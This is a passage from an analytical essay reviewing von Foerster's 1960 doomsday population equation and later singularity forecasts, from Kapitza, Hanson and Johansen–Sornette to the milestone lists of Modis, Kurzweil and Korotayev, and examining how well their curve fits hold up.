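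Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population. To hold the population steady, people would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Its suggestions include heavy taxes on larger families and space travel with no permit to return.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalled discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that it was hopeless to assume a fixed pattern of growth, and to persuade people to act before finite resources forced them to. The doomsday paper supports this reading, since its subtitle makes the infinity conditional on past growth continuing and its final page is about how to stop that growth. But von Foerster and his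 co-authors also did a real statistical fit, and it performed surprisingly well.

### How long the formula held

The second column below gives the formula's value at the middle of each year, and the third gives rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
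| November 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 |

For three decades the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. *Science* published two follow-ups in that period, "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, the halfway point, but the lead had almost gone by then. Moffett (1994), in *Population question revisited*, put the population at 5.6 billion, about what the formula gives for the start of that year.

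Conventional forecasters did worse for part of this time. They repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Writers disagree about when the formula failed. Shendruk put it in the 1990s, and TechSpot in the late 1970s, with the link between population and growth already weakening in the mid-1960s. The total population dropped below the curve in the 1990s, but the growth rate had dropped below the formula's much earlier. In 1960 the formula gave growth of 1.5% a year, and the population was growing by 2.0%. By 1980 the formula gave 2.1%, while actual growth had slowed to 1.8%. The total stayed above the curve for over a decade after the growth rate fell below it because the population had previously grown faster than the formula predicted.

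The growth rate also gives a date for the infinity. If φ is 2, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate. The astronomer von Hoerner used a 1972 population of 3.73 billion and growth of about 1.9% a year to get 54 years, which again gives 2026. On a true hyperbola, the time left falls by one year every year. In Kremer's data, it fell from about 120 years in 1900 to 50 in 1960, then rose to 56 in 1980. Growth since 2022 has been about 0.9% a year, which would put the infinity about 110 years away.

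The cause was a fall in births. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, noted that women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that the birth rate halved from 32 to 16 per thousand people. This halving is almost exactly the cut von Foerster's group had asked for. It came from the decisions of hundreds of millions of families, without a peoplo-stat.

Cohen said that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation leaves this out, but the paper allows for it. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon stop being a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found the letter in the archive, along with von Foerster's reply agreeing with her.

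### The objections, then and now

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) write in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that demographers disliked the paper's outlandish prediction, its lack of a supporting model and its suspiciously simple formula. Later researchers with more data got values of k from 0.7 to 1.

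All those values of k imply a blow-up, but at different times. The number of years left before it equals k divided by the growth rate, so with 2% growth in 1960, k = 1 puts the blow-up in 2010 and k = 0.7 puts it in 1995. The lack of a model behind the formula turned out to matter more than the value of k. A demographer who asked why births exceeded deaths would have had to consider incomes, schooling and contraception, which the formula leaves out and which later changed.

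In October 2026 *Science* revisited the paper in a news article, *Will the world end next month?*, and an essay by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha thought Birchenall treated the model's innovation, successes and final failure fairly but missed the tongue-in-cheek tone.

By 2026, public worry had shifted from too many people to too few births. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, says von Foerster was right that people would mostly find ways to feed themselves, and reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling births. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) covers an analysis that found humanity is probably having too few children to replace itself, for the first time.

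The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisited von Foerster's 1960 scenario with a model in which population could crash by 2064. In Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests*, Zaccone stressed that the model illustrates how sensitive populations may be to sudden change and is not a forecast, a caveat von Foerster did not spell out for his own scenario.

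Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues proposed using the history of population growth as a guide to the growth of AI, and concluded that limits in the system would prevent a catastrophic singularity in both. The comparison is weak because the fall in birth rates that slowed population growth has no obvious counterpart among machines.

### Removing the infinity

The physicist Sergei Kapitza thought the hyperbola was essentially right and needed only a repair near the end. With k = 1, the formula is N = C/(T − t), where T is the blow-up date, and the yearly increase is C/(T − t)². To keep the increase finite, Kapitza added a constant τ, comparable to the length of a human generation or working life:

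N′ = C/[(T − t)² + τ²]

While T is centuries away, τ makes almost no difference. The increase peaks at C/τ² at time T and then declines. Sandberg reported that this peak occurs in 2000 in the revised model.

If T is 2000, τ is 45 years and C is 163 billion, the population is 1.5 billion in 1900, 3.1 billion in 1960, 5.7 billion in 2000 and 7.6 billion in 2026. It grows by 80 million a year in 2000 and eventually levels off at πC/τ, or 11.4 billion. The values for 2000 and 2026 are about 8% too low, but they are far closer to the actual population than those from the original formula.

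A limit on reproduction doesn't explain the levelling off, because a cap on the growth rate, like the one considered for Kremer's model, would only turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. Kapitza's equation also makes future growth mirror past growth, so the population gains as many people in 2100 as it did in 1900. This symmetry comes from the curve he chose, not from anything about childbearing. The equation can't produce a falling population either, though Hart cites estimates of a peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century, probably followed by a decline.

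In 1975, Meyer and Vallée found faster-than-exponential growth, probably hyperbolic, in power, manufacturing, speed, typesetting and other fields. Each technology followed a logistic curve up to its own limit, and the hyperbola appeared only when new technologies replaced old ones.

This can happen only if the replacements come faster and faster. In the earlier example with φ = 1.1, where growth starts at 2% and the curve becomes infinite in year 500, the first tenfold improvement takes 103 years, the second 82 and the third 65. If each improvement required a new technology, inventors would have to keep shortening the interval without end. Meyer and Vallée didn't believe infinite growth was possible. They expected the hyperbola to give way either to a catastrophe or to what they called soft regulation, which is what happened with population.

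### Oscillations that speed up

Johansen and Sornette looked at world population, economic output and financial data in 2001, when population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They still found faster-than-exponential growth over most of the record, and estimated that the singularity would occur in 2052, give or take ten years.

Their curve is a power of the time left, (T − t)^β, but they let the exponent be a complex number. If its imaginary part is ω, the power law gains a wave:

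(T − t)^β × cos(ω log(T − t) + c)

Because the wave depends on the logarithm of the time left until T, its peaks get closer together as T approaches. The time left shrinks by the same factor from each peak to the next. If it halves, a peak 400 years before T is followed by peaks 200, 100 and 50 years before T.

Johansen and Sornette borrowed this form from physics, where similar oscillations appear before a material breaks under stress. If world history had such waves, they would help to fix the date of the singularity, T, because three peaks are enough to calculate it. Peaks in 1600, 1800 and 1900 give a T of 2000. But moving the last peak to 1910 changes T to 2044, and moving it to 1890 changes T to 1964.

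A wave's size, frequency and starting point also add three adjustable numbers to the fit. They let the curve follow bumps that have other causes, such as the Black Death, so it will nearly always match the past more closely than a smooth curve. The closer match is therefore poor evidence that the oscillations are real, especially since nobody has explained why births and deaths should follow the same pattern as cracks in metal.

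Johansen and Sornette concluded from the fit that the present era would end irreversibly and that no innovation of the familiar kind could prevent this, because innovation drives the growth that leads to the singularity. In the city model of Bettencourt and colleagues, by contrast, an innovation postpones the crisis. Johansen and Sornette took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had already begun. This makes their prediction hard to refute, because a gentle levelling off and a violent upheaval would both count as the end of an era.

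### Three exponential eras

In 1998 Hanson fitted a different shape to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his model, the economy spends most of history in long growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and shifts to a faster mode when a new way of living begins.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
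| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson fitted the data with a sum of four exponentials. He got a better fit, with the same number of adjustable constants, by combining three modes through an elasticity of substitution, which controls how smoothly one mode gives way to the next. A hyperbola fitted the data less well than the sum of exponentials.

In Hanson's fit, industry takes over from farming gradually, and the world economy is still approaching the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. That doubling time implies growth of nearly 12% a year, a rate world output has never sustained.

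Each change of mode took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If the next change follows this pattern, it will take less than about six years, and the economy will then double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson also suggested that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, which would put the next change in this century. These figures are extrapolated from two transitions, so they are little more than a suggestion of what is possible. Hanson's 1998 model of machine workers, which does include a mechanism, gave a doubling time of 18 months.

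Sandberg pointed out that this was the only model in his survey with several singularities in the past. The model also contradicts the common belief that growth has been speeding up recently, because growth does not speed up within a mode.

### Two curves through the same points

A hyperbola and a few exponentials can look almost identical. In the table below, the hyperbola is 1,000 divided by the number of years left, s. The other column adds three exponentials that grow at continuous rates of 0.2%, 1.5% and 12% a year:

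5.44e^(−0.002s) + 28e^(−0.015s) + 270e^(−0.12s)

| Years left | Hyperbola | Three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 111 |
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 0 | no finite value | 303 |

The two columns differ by at most 12% from 500 years before the blow-up until 5 years before it, although both quantities grow about a hundredfold. Ten years after the blow-up date, the sum of exponentials is 934 and growing by 12% a year.

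This is no coincidence. Mathematically, a hyperbola is a sum of infinitely many exponentials, one for every possible growth rate:

1/s = ∫ e^(−rs) dr, for r from 0 to infinity

Slow exponentials dominate the hyperbola far from the date of its singularity, and faster ones take over as that date approaches. A sum of a few well-spaced exponentials can therefore approximate the hyperbola until the fastest of them has taken over. After that, the approximation fails, because the hyperbola requires an endless series of faster growth modes. Fitting past data more carefully can't show whether any faster modes will appear.

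Past data could still show whether growth changed smoothly or in jumps. A sum of exponentials follows a hyperbola much less closely when the growth rates are a hundredfold apart, as in Hanson's fit. If the rates are regularly spaced by that factor, the sum varies between a third of the hyperbola's value and about 1.7 times that value. Good estimates of ancient population and output would reveal differences that large.

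### What the ancient figures can show

Recent re-analyses give the jumps some support. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues assembled 206 population values covering about the last 12,000 years. They found two periods of exponential growth spanning most of the first nine millennia, with the growth rate rising about 4.5-fold after roughly 5500 BC. The population later stayed near 200 million for over 500 years around Roman times. The hyperbola fitted very well only for the roughly 290 years up to the 1960s.

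Yakovenko reached a similar result in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Population growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster, and turned hyperbolic around 1700. Extending the hyperbolic part of the curve gives a singularity in 2030. On this account, von Foerster's hyperbolic law holds for about three hundred years rather than two thousand.

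These findings depend on the accuracy of the early numbers. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues smoothed theirs to reconcile scattered sources, which may have created some of the regularity. Even for AD 1, Kremer's estimate of 170 million is nearly twice the 95 million that von Foerster's formula gives. For earlier periods, as TechSpot notes, researchers infer population from sparse archaeological remains and from assumptions about technology, land use and density. If they assume that better tools supported more people, they partly build Kremer's theory into the data later used to test it.

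Figures for ancient output are less reliable than those for population, because they are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. Agreement between a population curve and an output curve therefore adds little evidence for the distant past.

In 2020, David Roodman tried to treat the uncertainty more formally. He fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a power-law growth equation that included random shocks, so that a plague or a boom moves the economy onto a new path instead of counting as an error around a fixed curve. His model still reached infinity, with a median date of 2047. But growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted, and the random shocks can't correct for errors in the historical data.

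Ben Garfinkel made that objection the same year. He argued that many estimates from before about 1500 are too close to guesswork to show whether growth was accelerating steadily, and that the clearest acceleration came around the Industrial Revolution. A single large acceleration fits a jump from one exponential growth rate to a faster one as well as it fits a hyperbola.

The modern figures are much more reliable, and they are evidence against the hyperbola. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations data up to 2023 weakens Kremer's link between population and growth. The added decades are a tiny part of the million-year record, but they strongly influence the fitted line because they contain the largest populations.

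## Series of historical milestones

Researchers who study turning points list the major events of history, measure the time between each one and the next, fit a curve to these intervals, and extend it to find when the intervals will shrink to zero or start to lengthen. There is no correct list of turning points to compare theirs with, whereas an estimate of world population in 1500 may be wrong but refers to a number that did exist.

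### Hawkins's mindsteps

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins, best known for his work on Stonehenge, called his turning points mindsteps. A mindstep is an irreversible change in how people see their place in the universe, which comes with inventions such as writing, printing or the rocket. Sandberg gave his equation for the year of mindstep n:

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048(1/4 + 1/4² + 1/4³ + … + 1/4ⁿ)

The series starts around 30,600 BC and continues with about 6100 BC, AD 11, 1543 and 1926. Each gap is a quarter as long as the one before. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, infinitely many mindsteps would occur before 98,048/3 − 30,629, which is late in 2053. As with shrinking doubling times, the limit follows from the assumed ratio.

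The equation passes exactly through 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun, and 1926, when Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. Those two dates and the ratio of 4 determine every number in it. The limit is the last date plus a third of the last gap, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the dates or the ratio.

| Change to the equation | Limit |
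|---|---|
| None | 2053 |
| Gaps shrink by a factor of 3 | 2117 |
| Gaps shrink by a factor of 5 | 2021 |
| 1450 (printing) instead of 1543 | 2084 |
| 1609 (the telescope) instead of 1543 | 2031 |
| 1957 (Sputnik) instead of 1926 | 2095 |

The equation was based on five data points, a number Sandberg followed with an exclamation mark. It placed the next mindstep in 2021. A supporter of the equation might cite the chatbots that appeared late in 2022, although Hawkins was writing about people's view of the cosmos. Hawkins thought that nobody had truly anticipated any of the mindsteps and that people had resisted most of them, which makes it hard to say whether one has happened.

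### Modis's complexity curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, collected 13 lists of milestones with a total of 302 dates, starting with the Big Bang. The lists included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a museum timeline and a list by the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into clusters and used these to define 28 "canonical" milestones.

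He then gave each milestone a complexity value by defining its importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assuming that all the milestones were equally important. The complexity added is therefore 1 divided by that time, in arbitrary units, and is not based on any measurement of complexity. By this rule, the milestone of about 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) added 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of 2 billion.

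Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number instead of its date. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before. In the other fit, total complexity follows a logistic curve, and the amount added per milestone peaks around 1990. Under the logistic fit, the next milestones would come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

The exponential fit predicted gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years between successive milestones, with all future milestones occurring in less than 26 years. Modis thought this absurd and preferred the logistic fit. The term "exponential" is misleading, because the growth is exponential only when measured per milestone. In calendar time, the gaps shrink by a constant factor, as Hawkins's do, so the rate of change becomes infinite in a finite time.

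Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic curve and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random errors would produce a worse fit if the curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right. Both are too high for him to reject either curve. Comparing the curves directly favours the logistic more strongly, but only if the error bars are right. Modis arbitrarily assigned an average error to milestones that appeared in only one list, including those of the last hundred years.

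The evidence for a slowdown is mostly one gap, the 45 years from 1950 to the internet in 1995. The exponential fit implies that the last three gaps should be about 129, 61 and 29 years, and in Modis's data they are 125, 50 and 45. Both ends of the last gap come from a list Modis wrote himself because the other lists covered the twentieth century so thinly. If he had chosen the personal computer of the late 1970s as the next milestone after 1950, that gap would have fitted the exponential almost perfectly.

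### Kurzweil's version and Modis's reply

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Sandberg cited a 2001 essay, but it predates Modis's paper. Kurzweil left out the complexity values and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on two logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence of continuing acceleration. He held that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes of approach, was doubling every decade.

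A doubling time of a decade can't describe the whole graph. If the rate of milestones had doubled every decade from 1500 and reached one every 45 years by 1950, the rate in 1500 would have been one every 1.6 quadrillion years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticized Kurzweil for not checking the data. Modis had wanted independent lists but admitted that he "did not succeed very well". Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis added them, and the other lists influenced both these dates and his own list. He also left out Boyer's last two milestones, in which people devastate the environment and then disappear, because he considered them futuristic. Kurzweil counted the average of 13 lists as another list, which let him claim 15 independent sources.

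These criticisms are sound, but they apply to Modis's curve as much as Kurzweil's. Modis's argument for a slowdown is weaker. He wrote that all real exponential growth is the early part of a logistic curve, but the percentage growth rate of world population rose for centuries, and on a logistic curve that rate falls from the start. He also objected that Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential seems to take off, depends on the scale of the graph, but then used the knee himself to argue that growth beyond it could be at most a hundredfold.

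In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered a different critic, the writer Kevin Kelly. Kurzweil explained that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside, and not a point of infinity.

### Crises, physics and energy

Three other studies in the survey used narrower kinds of event. Laurent Nottale and colleagues found that the main economic crises of Western civilisation came at shrinking intervals, converging around 2080. They used a log-periodic law, like the one Johansen and Sornette fitted to population, so the date is similarly sensitive to the timing of the last few crises.

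David LePoire assigned discoveries in the history of physics to subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and plotted what fraction of each subfield's results physicists had found by each date. The curves were roughly logistic. Assuming physics as a whole also followed a logistic curve, he put its midpoint in 1925, which would mean the singularity, in the sense of fastest progress, is already past. But if the total is the number of results known today, every such curve has to reach 100% by today, whether or not discoveries are running out.

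Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history*, tried to identify transitions by a physical criterion instead of personal judgement, defining each as a step from one steady level of energy flow to another. According to Sandberg, the gaps between transitions shrank as a power law, and Aunger expected the next transition to begin near 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. But the transitions had stopped getting shorter over the past century, and Aunger concluded that there would be no singularity. A physical criterion is better than choosing events by their fame, although someone still has to decide which energy technologies count.

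### Why recent events crowd together

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, and then explained why readers shouldn't trust it. On his list, modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, people invented the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before, and agriculture began 128 lifetimes before. The later intervals continue to halve. He allowed an error of a little over 10% on each date.

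With an allowance of 10% either way, the permitted dates cover about 29% of a logarithmic timeline. If seven famous events are available for each interval, the chance that at least one falls within the permitted dates is about 91%, even if the events are scattered at random.

Schmidhuber said he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the singularity, so he might have noticed only the patterns that suited him. He imagined a historian in 1525 doing the same thing. Western printing had appeared around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the series would converge in 1540.

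Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people may give equal space in memory, and in history books, to periods that double in length as they go back. A chronicler doing this might pick events from 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago. Each gap is half the one before, so the series converges on the year in which the chronicler is writing. This would explain why a forecaster in any century could conclude that the convergence was near.

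Sandberg raised the same problem. People have more information about recent events, which may also seem more dramatic, and they can easily choose points that fit their expectations, even unconsciously. He also warned about biased choices of models, which add to the problem.

Sagan's calendar shows how much the format of a list can matter. It compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling the calendar one slot at a time, and the last eleven entries are spaced 400 to 500 years apart. Sagan's was the only list to cover the whole period with its own dates, and it shows no acceleration over the past 5,000 years.

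Modis sorted the 302 dates into intervals that grew logarithmically towards the past, choosing them so that each contained one cluster. This made the canonical milestones likely to be fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, which looks like acceleration.

### Do independent lists agree?

Defenders of the method reply that people working separately have reached the same answer. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cited calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers that he said pointed to the middle of this century.

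Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, disputed that account but found an agreement of his own. He compared Modis's milestones with 20 "biospheric revolutions" listed by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The two men hadn't known of each other's work and had no source in common. Korotayev had many complaints about how they chose and dated their events, but took the lists seriously once he saw how well the same kind of curve fitted both. For Modis's milestones, the number per year was:

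2.054/(2029 − t)

The curve fitted to Kurzweil's list is a hyperbola with φ = 2, although Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential. Its doubling time is half the time left before 2029, so the doubling time falls to the ten years Kurzweil gave only around 2009. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, but one that goes to infinity in 2027 instead of 2029. Both fits accounted for about 99.9% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.999).

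The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so the longest gaps must be among the oldest events. Dates placed at random on a logarithmic timeline, with the same average spacing as Modis's, would give an R² of about 0.97. The lists are more regular than that, but Modis's clusters explain part of the regularity, and anyone looking for turning points of equal importance may space them out without meaning to.

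The date of the blow-up depends on very few events, because moving it by a decade makes no visible difference to a gap of a billion years. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the gap from 1775 to 1900 taken alone would put the blow-up in 2032, the gap from 1900 to 1950 in 2003, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 in 2042. The last gap in Panov's series ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, which is an odd choice for a series that also includes the origin of life.

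| Events | Who analysed them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's revolutions | Panov | Blow-up in 2004 |
| Panov's revolutions | Korotayev | Blow-up in 2027 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | Blow-up in 2029 |
| Modis's milestones | Modis | Peak about 1990 |
| Richard Coren's 13 transitions | Modis | Peak about 1860 |

Panov and Korotayev used essentially the same list of milestones but got singularity dates 23 years apart. Modis described 1860 as agreeing exceptionally well with 1990. That is fair on a scale of 15 billion years, but a 130-year gap is too large for someone who wants to know whether change is slowing down now.

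In each list, events crowd together towards the present, as Schmidhuber's memory rule predicts. Lists compiled around 2000 in Moscow and Geneva could therefore both converge on the early twenty-first century even if their chroniclers shared no sources. Lists compiled in earlier centuries would provide a better test. If those also converge near their own dates, the convergence comes from the chroniclers rather than from history itself.

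Korotayev had evidence from population data, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. Von Foerster's population curve also put the singularity in 2027, and Korotayev cited calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between revolutions, while the gaps between them shrank by a similar factor. If more people produce more inventions, as in Kremer's model, milestones should come at a rate proportional to population. This is a good reason to think some of the acceleration in human history is real. But population growth can't explain why the age of the dinosaurs lies on the same line, and population stopped following the curve in the 1970s.

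Korotayev interpreted 2029 as an inflexion point, after which change slows down, and didn't expect a blow-up then either. He thought the slowdown had begun decades earlier. If the hyperbola had held, between five and six milestones would have occurred from 1995 to the end of 2026, each comparable to the steam engine or the discovery of the structure of DNA.

### Milestones since 2000

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, written with twenty more years of data, Modis noted that the exponential fit had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. Someone expecting acceleration might have nominated the smartphone, deep learning and gene editing, and there is no rule for deciding whether these count. But the fit also predicted an endless series of further milestones by about 2020, and nobody can list such a series.

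The logistic fit put the next milestone around 2033, and Modis thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, at least eight years ahead of that date. Modis refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, which moved the next milestone to about 2050. In 2002 he had placed the peak of change in 1990, but the new curve moves the peak to "around our times", with the decline still to come.
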